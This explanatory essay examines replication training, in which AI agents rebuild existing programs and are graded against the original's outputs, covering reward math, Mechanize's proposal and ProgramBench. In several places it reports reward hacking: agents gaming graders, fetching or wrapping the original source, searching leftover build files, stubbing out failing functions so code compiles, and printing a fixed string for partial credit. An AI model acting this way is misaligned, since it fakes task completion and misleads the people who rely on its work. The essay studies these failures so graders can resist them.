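# Training AI agents by having them rebuild existing software

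## How an existing program can grade a copy of itself

Replication training is a method of training AI agents to write software. In each task, the agent receives an existing program, called the reference program, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. An automatic procedure then runs both programs on the same inputs and scores the new one based on which results match. In 2025, the startup Mechanize named the method and proposed using it at very large scale.

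*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) defines a software engineering agent as a language model plus a scaffold, the software that connects the model to a terminal. The model only takes in and produces text, so the scaffold picks out the commands in that text, runs them and passes back the results, which the model uses to write its next command. An agent can run hundreds of commands in one attempt at a programming task as it reads files, edits code, compiles it and looks at what went wrong.

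### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent in an environment, which consists of a task, the sandbox, files and tools needed to attempt it, and a grader that automatically scores the finished work. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a loop in which the model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

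"Well" usually means better than the model's other attempts at the same task. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 attempts per question. The algorithm gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt out of eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.125, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. The score does not show which step of the successful attempt mattered, so the update makes every step in it more likely.

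The first DeepSeek training run went through more than five million attempts, far too many for people to grade. DeepSeek used fixed rules instead, checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running a program against test cases. It avoided using a second neural network to grade these problems because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders. Getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

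Programming suits RL because a computer can run the code and check it. However, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on coding tasks, warns that tests may overlook required behavior. This problem is worse for long-horizon tasks, which would take a skilled person days or weeks, because they have far more behavior to check and give an agent hours to find flaws in the tests.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) illustrates the labor involved. The benchmark has 20 tasks by 11 authors, who estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. Every task needed a human-written solution and a set of hidden tests, which the agent never sees while it works. The team then tried each candidate task on a few strong agents and had another agent look for ways to pass without doing the work. Even so, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of 1,300 recorded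 attempts.

Building tasks with such care is expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. They said a complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. They named resistance to reward hacking as the first mark of quality, and said the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while producing more tasks.

### The reference program as oracle

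Software testers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Testing a program requires an oracle, anything that gives the correct output for a chosen input. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) called judging a test's result the ugliest problem in testing, since nobody can work out by hand what a large program should do on millions of inputs.

While working on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, McKeeman developed a method of finding bugs by giving several comparable programs the same machine-generated input and looking for disagreements. If four C compilers compile the same test program and one resulting program prints a different number from the others, one of the compilers probably has a bug. The method uses computer time to save human effort, and it exposed new compiler bugs at DIGITAL every day.

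He also thought it could help in replacing old software. Customers rely on what the old compiler does, so a new one has to do the same. Comparing the two can flag every result that differs, "correct or not". Replication training is this second use, with an agent writing the replacement. In one task from Desai and colleagues, the agent builds a C compiler in the language Rust, and 896 tests compare it with gcc, a standard C compiler.

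When two programs disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, lists this as a limitation of checking a program against an independently written one. Replication training avoids the problem by treating the reference program as correct, bugs included. The grader then doesn't need to determine which program is wrong, but an agent may earn points for reproducing a mistake.

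The usual objection to using reference programs as oracles is that there are too few of them. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that a trusted reference implementation can give precise verdicts, but real projects frequently lack one. This is a serious problem for testing new software but much less of one for creating training tasks, which can be based on programs that already exist. The method can't be used, however, for software that nobody has written yet.

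The existing program supplies correct outputs with almost no effort, but someone must still choose the inputs, and most possible inputs are useless. Random characters sent to a C compiler rarely get past the part that splits text into tokens, so they leave almost all of the compiler untested. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of input, from random characters up to generated programs modeled on realistic ones. Reaching the higher levels meant building detailed knowledge of C into the generator. Command-line flags and configuration files are also inputs, though they are easy to forget. The first time McKeeman's team generated flags at random, they found a compiler that could not compile its own header files.

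Someone must also decide which differences count. The C standard leaves some behavior and the wording of error messages up to each compiler's author, so two compilers can disagree and both be correct. McKeeman's team printed only a few significant digits of decimal numbers so that rounding would not raise false alarms. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives an example from sorting. If two records have the same key, either order may be legal, so a test that accepts only one order can fail a correct program.

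### All-or-nothing grading and partial credit

In an invented example, the reference program is a command-line word counter that reads a text file and prints the number of lines, words and characters. A test author picks 20 files, runs the word counter on each and saves what it prints. An agent that can run the word counter but cannot see the 20 files writes a copy, and its output matches on 18 of them. The copy fails on a file whose last line has no line break and on one with accented letters, where it counts bytes instead of characters.

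Under partial credit the copy scores 18/20, or 0.9. Under all-or-nothing grading it scores 0, the same as a program that prints nothing.

A person has to choose the test inputs and decide which differences in output count as failures. If none of the 20 files contains a tab, a copy that separates words only at spaces could score a perfect 1, even if the original also separates them at tabs. If the original pads its columns with extra spaces, the test author has to decide whether a copy that prints single spaces has failed.

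The choice between the two scores affects whether the model learns anything. When every attempt in a group gets the same score, each score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, a paper from the data company Surge AI, work out how often this happens under all-or-nothing grading. Let each of G attempts pass all the tests with probability q, independently of the others. All of them pass with probability q^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^G, so the group teaches nothing with probability

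q^G + (1 − q)^G

For q = 0.1 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9^8, or 43%. At q = 0.05, the second term is 66%.

Long tasks lower q. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, point out that a single wrong decision after hours of correct work is enough to reduce the score to zero. Suppose a program has 100 separate behaviors and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently. It then gets all 100 right about 13% of the time, and 32% of groups of eight provide no training signal. With 200 behaviors, the chance of a perfect copy drops below 2% and 87% of groups provide no signal, even though the agent's accuracy on each behavior is unchanged. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

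One remedy is to make more attempts per task. At q = 0.1, doubling the group to 16 cuts the wasted share from 43% to 19% but doubles the compute per task. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups with uniform results and samples more tasks until the batch is full, which keeps each update useful. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the discarded groups come disproportionately from the hardest tasks, which are the ones long-horizon training is meant to teach. Liu and colleagues keep all-or-nothing scores but save the state of the machine after every turn, so that a failed attempt can resume from a promising point without repeating hours of setup.

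Partial credit is simpler to give. A copy that matches the original on 18 files scores higher than one that matches on 12, so a group of attempts can provide a training signal even if none is perfect.

It is less clear whether partial credit teaches the right thing. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on short contest-style problems, using both partial credit and all-or-nothing credit. In their main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the two versions ended about level, solving 40.9% and 40.6% of test problems on the first try. Another model finished about two percentage points lower with partial credit.

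Their explanation is that the share of tests passed can be a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. One problem required computing products of matrix entries modulo 12345. A solution that multiplied everything into one huge number and then divided passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a sounder attempt with a small bug scored lower. In 116 of the 318 problems where the failed attempts included both fixable programs and ones with an unsuitable approach, a program with an unsuitable approach scored highest.

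A badly chosen partial reward can teach a model to ignore the problem. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a model got 0.2 points for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. It learned to earn those points by writing programs that only printed a fixed string, such as "0".

I would expect partial credit to fare better on rebuilt programs.

Most tests for a contest problem run one core algorithm on inputs of different sizes, while the tests for a whole program cover many features that can work or fail separately. The share of tests passed should therefore track how much the agent has built more closely for a whole program than for a contest problem. None of these experiments checked that, and Yang and colleagues are wary of the measure even for evaluation, because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. They count a task as resolved only when the agent's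 program passes every test, and use the share of tests passed only to compare models.

### Behavior, source code and Commit0

A grader of this kind checks only a program's output, its exit code and the files it writes, so the copy can use another programming language, other algorithms and a different layout and still earn full marks. Copying the original's source code would defeat the purpose, so Yang and colleagues remove the source, set the program's permissions so that the agent can run it but not read it, and treat looking up the code online as cheating. The same tests could also grade a translation, such as a port from Go to Rust, but a programmer doing the port can read the source to learn what the program does, whereas an agent with only the running program and its manual has to find out by experiment.

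For *Commit0*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took 54 Python libraries, emptied the body of every public function and deleted the private functions. The agent received what was left, along with the documentation and the library's original unit tests, and had to fill in the code. Its score was the share of those tests that passed. Because unit tests call functions by name, the agent had to keep the library's structure. It could run the tests as often as it liked while working.

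None of the agents tested, which used models from 2024, rebuilt a full library. On the 16 easier libraries, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 18% of the tests with its first draft and 29% after revising it in response to test results.

Commit0 had no original program to run, so it took its correct answers from the tests that the libraries' developers had already written. This limited the choice of libraries, and Zhao and colleagues accepted only those with thorough documentation and tests that could cover more than 90% of the code. If a reference program still runs, a benchmark builder does not need the developers' tests and can generate new ones by running the program on fresh inputs.

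## The 2025 proposal from Mechanize

In their June 2025 essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil named replication training and predicted that it would be the next big step in improving AI models. They support this forecast with an analogy and a short calculation, and they report no training run.

They also had a commercial interest in predicting that labs will need far more RL environments, because Mechanize builds these environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the three founders came from Epoch AI, which also published Barber and Denain's interviews about the market for environments.

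### The analogy with GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before it, researchers usually trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task, such as translating or answering questions. GPT-3 could often match those specialized models after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Training on much more text had made much of that fine-tuning unnecessary.

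Barnett and colleagues thought RL in 2025 was still at the earlier stage. Labs took a pretrained model and trained it on a small number of specialized environments. The model did well in those environments, but its performance dropped quickly outside them. If labs trained on thousands of varied environments instead, they expected the resulting models to adapt to entirely new tasks. They offer no measurements to support this.

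The obstacle was the supply of RL environments, which labs were building more or less by hand. Nobody could have pretrained GPT-3 if its makers had needed to write the training text themselves. Software, like text, is already plentiful on the internet, and people wrote it for reasons unrelated to training models.

### What a replication task asks for

Each replication task pairs the reference program with a detailed specification. The agent's program passes if it behaves identically to the reference and fails otherwise.

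Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with simple command-line tools that implement obscure hashing and encryption algorithms. These are easy to grade. A hashing tool always gives the same output for the same input, and a mistake in almost any step scrambles the whole result, so a wrong copy rarely passes by luck. Websites, professional software and games would come later.

Mechanize expects such tasks to train five skills that models lacked in 2025. To copy a 10,000-line encryption tool, an agent must read long instructions accurately, carry them out without errors, and notice and recover from its own mistakes. It must also work consistently through a project that would take a person a month, and keep going when it meets an obstacle instead of settling for something that looks "good enough".

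All five skills concern carrying out a plan that someone else has set. None involves deciding what the program should do, because a replication task specifies that in advance.

The binary verdict also suits month-long tasks poorly. Agents so rarely copy a large program perfectly that they would learn nothing from many groups of attempts. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

### Six thousand years of tasks

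To estimate how much material RL would need, Barnett and colleagues measure each task by the time a person would take to do it. Their starting point is DeepSeek-R1, which they describe as trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

These are years of work around the clock. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years.

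GPT-3's training text was far larger, at 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words at a typical three-quarters of a word per token. A person writing 20 words a minute without stopping would need about 21,000 years to write that much, which is consistent with the proposal's figure of tens of thousands of years.

Mechanize estimates that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. It then considers a lab that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining a leading model, or about 6 × 10^26 operations. Multiplying the task time by the same factor of a thousand gives about 6,000 years. Because of the uncertainties, Mechanize settles on 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

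The multiplication depends on several things staying the same, as the parts of the compute bill show:

RL compute = problems × passes through the problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt × operations per token

Barnett and colleagues explicitly assume that future training will use as many passes over the data (epochs) and as many attempts per problem (the group size) as DeepSeek did. They also rely on the unstated assumptions that a minute of human work corresponds to the same number of tokens and that each token requires the same number of operations, although larger models use more operations per token.

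The starting figure is uncertain as well. DeepSeek's first run made more than five million attempts at 16 per question, which is enough for only somewhat over 300,000 different problems, so 600,000 may be too high. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different totals:

| Assumption changed | Task time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5,700 years |
| 300,000 starting problems instead of 600,000 | 2,850 years |
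| Four times as many attempts per problem | 1,425 years |
| Ten times as many operations per token | 570 years |
| 15 minutes of human work per problem instead of five | 17,100 years |

Even the lowest of these totals is a hundred times the task time that Mechanize attributes to DeepSeek-R1, so the proposal's main point still holds: RL on that scale would need far more tasks than labs had.

Mechanize compares the target to Windows Server 2008, the game GTA V and Red Hat Linux 7.1, and says each took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort. If those are ordinary working years, each project took about 20 million hours. The 6,000-year target, counted around the clock, is about 50 million hours, or two and a half such projects. The section on ProgramGym covers how many smaller programs would be needed.

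### Why software is harder to use than text

When a model is trained to predict the next token in a page of text, the page already contains the correct answer. A lab may filter the text, but nobody has to write questions or grade answers.

Besides designing the tests, someone has to get the original program to build and run in a sandbox and supply a specification, since few programs come with a complete one. If the tests check something the specification leaves out, the agent can fail for lack of information rather than lack of skill. A language model can draft a specification from the source code, or the agent can learn the behavior by running the original program, but a person or another model still has to check that the task is fair.

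Text also provides a denser training signal. Every token in pretraining gives the model something to learn from, whereas a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information about an entire attempt. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that RL on long chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. If an agent spends 500,000 tokens rebuilding a program, a pass-or-fail grade yields at most one bit per 500,000 tokens. Partial credit helps a little, because a score out of 100 tests has 101 possible values and can therefore carry up to 6.7 bits.

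Counting bits is only a loose comparison, because knowing whether a whole program works may be more useful than knowing the next word. But the comparison is still a reason to doubt that a thousandfold increase in RL compute would bring the kind of gains that scaling brought in pretraining.

### The turn to expensive tasks

Barnett and colleagues concede that writing thorough tests takes substantial engineering effort. Two months later, the same three authors argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that labs should spend roughly as much on creating a task as on the compute used to train on it, since a poor task wastes that compute.

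Mechanize valued the compute at $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for output from the model Grok 4. With 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, one training run costs $96 per task. If a lab uses the task in five runs, the total is $480, which matches Mechanize's advice to spend at least about $500 per task. The company expected attempts to grow to 500,000 tokens within a year, which would raise the total to $2,400.

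The authors attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 attempts per question. Using 16 reduces the later total to $600. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Those prices are compatible with the lower estimate but mostly below the few thousand dollars Mechanize forecast.

This second essay is in tension with the first. The June essay's case for using existing software was that it could supply tasks in enormous numbers. The August essay predicted that labs would move from automatically generated tasks to ones that experts craft individually, and it did not mention replication training. Both can be right if existing programs supply the ideas and the correct outputs while people do everything else, but then the tasks would cost far more than text.

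Mechanize's public example fits that reading. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes a single task in which an agent writes a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that imitates the console and runs its games. Part of the grader feeds prerecorded button presses to the agent's emulator and to Mesen2, an established emulator, then compares the picture on every frame.

The comparison works because the console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses always produce the same gameplay. The test set excludes the few games whose cartridges contain motion or light sensors. Even so, Mechanize took several rounds to develop the grading. It now describes its approach as "quality-first, quantity-second".

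According to its page for job applicants, Mechanize has about 35 staff, and one engineer typically takes a week to produce a task. Coming up with an idea and a first version of the grader is usually easy, and most of the week goes into making the grader fair and reliable. Engineers combine ordinary tests with written criteria that a language model applies. Some tasks are open-ended, such as looking for problems in a new feature, so the company's work now extends well beyond copying programs.

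By a rough calculation, this is far from the June target. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Spread over 50 million hours of human work, $1 billion is $20 an hour, so a $2,000 task would have to represent 100 hours. Rebuilding a whole program can easily take that long. But if every person at Mechanize finished one such task a week for 50 weeks, the company would produce 175,000 hours of tasks, or 20 years out of roughly 6,000. Mechanize expects to automate more of the process with AI, and would have to automate most of it to reach 6,000 years.

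### Copying software as real work

Barnett and colleagues also concede that everyday software engineering rarely involves exact copying, with exceptions such as moving a program to another language or replacing an old system. In 2026, agents took on several such projects.

The largest concerned Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory, partly because its programming language, Zig, requires programmers to release memory by hand. Rust automates much of this and rejects many of the remaining mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude model that did the translation.

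Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. The first full draft did not work at all, and one round of reorganizing produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents then worked through.

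Bun already had a test suite that did not depend on the language Bun was written in, and that makes nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. The new program passed the suite on all six supported platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted, before Sumner adopted it. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do it.

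Sumner later counted 19 regressions that even this suite had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line registered a file inside a check on the result. Zig always ran that line, but Rust drops that kind of check from finished builds, so those builds never registered the file. The agents also replaced functions that had errors with empty ones when Sumner asked for code that would compile. In training, a grader that checked only whether the code compiled would have rewarded them for this.

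Translating Bun was easier than a replication task in one respect, because the agents could read the original source code. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini ran a project that was closer to building from scratch. He had 16 agents write a C compiler in Rust without internet access, as he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

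The 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because they all kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then used an existing compiler, GCC, as the oracle. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault probably lay in the files left to the new compiler, and the agents could narrow it down by handing some of those back to GCC. This let each agent work on a different bug.

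Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback, and he warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the grader is nearly perfect. The finished compiler also shows how much checking for correct output can miss. It produced slower code with all its optimizations on than GCC did with all of its off. It also still had to call GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

Carlini built the compiler to test what models could do, so it is weaker evidence than Bun that anyone needs this kind of work. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code and saw wider demand. According to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner expects AI to take over manual rewrites and translation, a large category of engineering work, while design becomes more important.

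Hobbyists who reconstruct old video games do a stricter kind of copying called matching decompilation, in which they turn a game's machine code back into C source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes using Claude Code to do this for a Game Boy Advance game from 2001, with 51% of the code finished at the time of writing. The grader compares the bytes, so it needs no test inputs.

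Yet code that matches perfectly can still be poor. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis wants code that a programmer of that era might plausibly have written, which makes later functions easier to reconstruct. A strange construction that happens to trigger the right compiler quirk doesn't help with those functions.

These projects largely answer the objection that copying software is an artificial task. Rewrites were rare partly because they took so much work. Sumner says that without AI, the realistic choice was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing bugs. As rewrites get easier, exact copying should become a more common job. But people still decided what to copy, which language to use and when the result was good enough, and replication tasks don't train agents to make those decisions.

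### Doubts about transfer

Even if copying software is useful, practicing it may not make a model better at anything else. In late 2025, two well-known skeptics expressed doubt that RL on many separate tasks would produce general ability.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, objects to building environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, that makes "all this pre-baking pointless", and if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not close. Patel, a podcaster, is an investor in Mechanize, so his argument goes against his financial interest.

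Patel's main example is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a lab could easily train a model for that. Patel replies that her job includes many small tasks like this, which vary between laboratories and even from day to day. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training program for each task.

Patel addresses the counterargument that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks most jobs depend too much on local knowledge. Replication training differs slightly from the approach he criticizes, because it aims to teach habits such as checking one's work and uses the particular encryption tool only as practice. Those habits would be useful in many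 jobs if they carried over.

He also doubts the comparison with pretraining, where performance improved predictably as compute grew by several orders of magnitude. No comparable public trend exists for RL. He cites Ord's estimate that RL compute might have to grow a millionfold to give a boost similar to the one between successive GPT generations. If gains rise with the logarithm of compute, the thousandfold increase in the Mechanize essay would deliver half that boost. But Ord based his estimate on a few public charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models, and Mechanize claims that better and more varied environments would improve the return on compute.

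Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more concerned with how models learn. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student.

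Sutskever also points out that labs have to choose the environments for RL, whereas in pretraining they didn't have to choose data because they used everything. This difference bears directly on the GPT-3 analogy. He suspects that labs take inspiration from the benchmarks on which they want to look good, which could help explain why models do better on tests than in real use.

Replication training would reduce that problem, since a lab could use existing software instead of designing tasks around a benchmark. But some of the problem would remain, because every task would be to match a fixed original, whether the software is a compiler, a game or an accounting package. A model trained on thousands of these tasks might come to resemble Sutskever's first student, but skilled at copying software instead of at programming contests.

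In *How to fully automate software engineering*, published in May 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) of Mechanize acknowledge that RL produces models that are good at narrow tasks and poor outside them. They call this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They write that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough computing power, and that RL environments for software work were similarly scarce in 2025. With richer environments, they expect models to develop general skills and eventually to learn from experience on the job, an ability that Patel later said models lack.

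The disagreement is therefore about whether more varied practice can produce that ability or whether it requires a new way of learning. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* responds to a narrower hope, that RL has disappointed only because the environments were bad and that good ones will soon cause a jump. It argues that better environments are unlikely to push progress above the existing trend. Steady gains remain possible, but this counts against a sudden "GPT-3 moment". The MindForge experiments, covered in a later section, directly measure transfer to other coding work.

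In their essay on replication training, Barnett and colleagues doubt that the method will be the last step before AI can do all human labor. They think it could produce agents that complete very complex software projects from precise specifications but remain poor at management and at planning outside software. The May essay gives one reason. An automatic grader can check code against a thorough test suite, but it has much more trouble judging whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't know exactly what they want, or whether the agent's code will still be easy to change a year later.

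## ProgramBench: turning a program into a test suite

Mechanize conceded that someone has to write thorough tests before an existing program can be used to grade a copy of it. In ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford released in May 2026, an agent writes most of the tests. The benchmark has 200 tasks and 248,853 hidden tests. It is meant for evaluating models, but the same pipeline could produce training tasks, so it helps show how much work it takes to build a grader.

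### From repository to task

The pipeline starts with a public GitHub repository whose code compiles into a standalone program. Almost all the chosen programs are in Rust, Go, C or C++. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark built on ProgramBench, points out that a Python program would not work because the file that runs is also the source code, so the agent under test could read it. The programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. They include FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, and a small tool that draws a clock in the terminal.

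For each repository, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiles the program, writes the tests, and removes everything that reveals how the program works, leaving only the user documentation. Compiling usually costs the most, because the agent has to find build instructions and install whatever is missing.

At first, Yang and colleagues compiled each program in the environment that the agent under test would later use, then had another agent clean up to hide the source code. The cleanup agent reliably deleted the source files but often missed caches and leftover build files, which agents under test found. The final version compiles the program in one container and copies only the executable into a fresh one. It also deletes the version history, which could identify the original project.

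The program is execute-only, so the agent cannot decompile it. The agent also has no internet access, because agents that had it often fetched the original source. Before grading, the pipeline deletes any file identical to the original program, since some agents had submitted the original inside a thin wrapper. According to the data company Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team later wrote about agents reward hacking even with the internet blocked.

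The environment includes sample files if the tests use images, audio or an obscure file format. It doesn't include samples of common text formats, so an agent rebuilding the PHP interpreter has to write its own PHP scripts to try out. ProgramBench excludes programs that need a remote server, such as a chess client that connects to lichess.org.

ProgramBench capped spending on the agent at $3 per job, or $9 per task. The whole benchmark therefore cost at most $1,800 in model use, within the usual price range Barber and Denain reported for a single training task. That figure excludes the time the researchers spent working through several versions of the pipeline and auditing all 200 tasks.

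Attempting a task can cost more than building it. Attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $27 each, so a training group of 16 would cost about $430, nearly 50 times the cap for building the task. Mechanize's rule is to match spending on a task to the cost of the compute used to train on it. Under that rule, a lab could spend far more on the tests than ProgramBench did.

### Choosing what to test

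Of the 200 repositories, 141 already had tests, but most were unit tests, which can't grade a copy that has different functions. Lead author John Yang said in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* that people would take a long time to write replacements, and he doubted that anyone but an FFmpeg expert could write a good test suite for FFmpeg.

When Yang and colleagues asked an agent for a comprehensive suite in a single request, it wrote about 28 tests per program. Splitting the request into six narrower ones, on topics such as help text and configuration files, raised this to 52. Letting the agent measure its progress by line coverage worked much better. Line coverage is the share of lines in the original source code that run at least once during the tests. The agent reads the source, writes tests, sees which lines have not run yet and writes more tests to reach them. It also reuses any suitable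 tests from the repository, which make up about a fifth of the total. The final suites have a median of 770 tests.

Each test is a short script that runs the program and checks what happens. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random data and confirms that zstd's integrity check accepts the file. It then changes one byte and confirms that the check fails.

In a sample of 100 programs, the generated suites ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Among their harder tasks, Yang and colleagues found 12 large programs whose developers test whole-program behavior. For these, the generated suites covered less than the developers' suites, 62% of the lines compared with 66%, and on four programs the generated suite was more than ten percentage points behind. The generated suite for FFmpeg covered 47% of the lines, so a copy could leave out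 whatever the other 53% do and still get a perfect score.

A test can also run a line of code without checking its result. For example, a test might make a program print its help text and check only that the program exits without an error. This covers some lines, but almost any program would pass. The pipeline therefore scans the tests for weak patterns, such as accepting either of two outputs or searching for a very short piece of text (in one test, a single asterisk). The agent must then revise the flagged tests.

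Yang and colleagues checked whether this helped by running the tests on a dummy program that was obviously wrong. The dummy passed 18.5% of the tests written without the quality checks and 3.7% of those written with them. The pipeline then deletes the tests that the dummy still passes, along with any that the original program fails even once. The quality checks lowered four leading models' pass rates by 20 to 30 percentage points but did not change their ranking.

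Some of the remaining tests are lenient, so how closely a copy has to match the original depends on which test covers a feature. In a published example for the database DuckDB, the test loads two rows, queries the names with a value above 150, and checks that "Bob" appears in the output and "Alice" does not. A copy that prints Bob in the wrong table format passes this test. An example for FFmpeg requires the output to match byte for byte.

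Egashira and colleagues tested how well agents choose test inputs without the source code or a coverage tool. They took 165 of the ProgramBench programs and made an average of 74 mutants of each. A mutant is a version of the original program with one deliberate fault. Agents then wrote a test suite from a detailed specification. Claude Opus 5's tests did best, catching 55.5% of the mutants, while GPT-5.6 Sol's caught 37.7%.

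The researchers then let GPT-5.6 Sol also run the original program. The share of its tests that the original passed rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the tests caught only 38.1% of the mutants. Running the original helped the model correct some wrong expected outputs, which were already rare, but barely affected which inputs it chose.

One such gap appeared in the tests for ast-grep, a code search tool that accepts several files at once. GPT-5.6 Sol had tested the command with only one file, so it missed a mutant that ignored the second file. Measuring line coverage might not have revealed the gap, since processing one file can run every line of a loop that handles many.

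Egashira and colleagues kept only the mutants that an existing test caught, so ProgramBench's own suites catch every mutant, and the experiment can't measure how many faults those suites miss. It did reveal some defects in them. Egashira and colleagues dropped 35 of the 200 programs and removed an average of 5.7% of the tests from the rest, because the tests gave inconsistent results, needed the internet or exceeded the researchers' limits on computing resources. Those limits may explain some of the removals, since they allowed only two processor cores, while ProgramBench allows agents 20.

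They also found tests that required the program to crash at a particular line of its source code. A useful copy has no reason to do this, but the tests fit Yang and colleagues' rule that any stable behavior visible from outside is fair to test. They adopted the rule because, after several rounds of labeling, they decided that separating meaningful behavior from accidents of the implementation was too subjective. Whether the eighth decimal place matters, for example, depends on what the program is for. They argue that the rule is fair because the agent can run the same command on the original and see the result. Their audit found no tests that used undocumented options.

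### How far to trust a perfect score

A copy that passes every test may still differ from the original on untested inputs, although failing a sound test does show a difference. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) grades reconstructed C functions by a similar comparison, so it treats its match rate as an upper bound on agreement across all valid inputs.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose a copy is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs, and each of n tests uses an input drawn at random, independently of the others. The copy passes every test with probability

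(1 − e)^n

The table applies this to the smallest, median and largest suites in ProgramBench.

| Tests in the suite | Wrong on 1% of inputs | Wrong on 0.1% | Wrong on 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 11% | 80% | 98% |
| 770 | 0.04% | 46% | 93% |
| 14,645 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | 23% |

With 770 tests, a copy that is wrong on 1% of inputs almost never passes them all, but a copy that is wrong on 0.1% passes almost half the time. Catching the second copy with 95% probability would take about 3,000 tests. When training rewards only a perfect score, adding tests makes the reward more reliable but also harder to earn, so the agent receives it less often.

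Real tests are not drawn at random, which can make them better or worse than random tests at finding faults. People seldom give zstd a damaged file, so a copy without the integrity check would be wrong on only a tiny fraction of everyday inputs, and random tests would nearly always miss the fault. The zstd suite catches it because the agent read about the integrity check and wrote a test for it.

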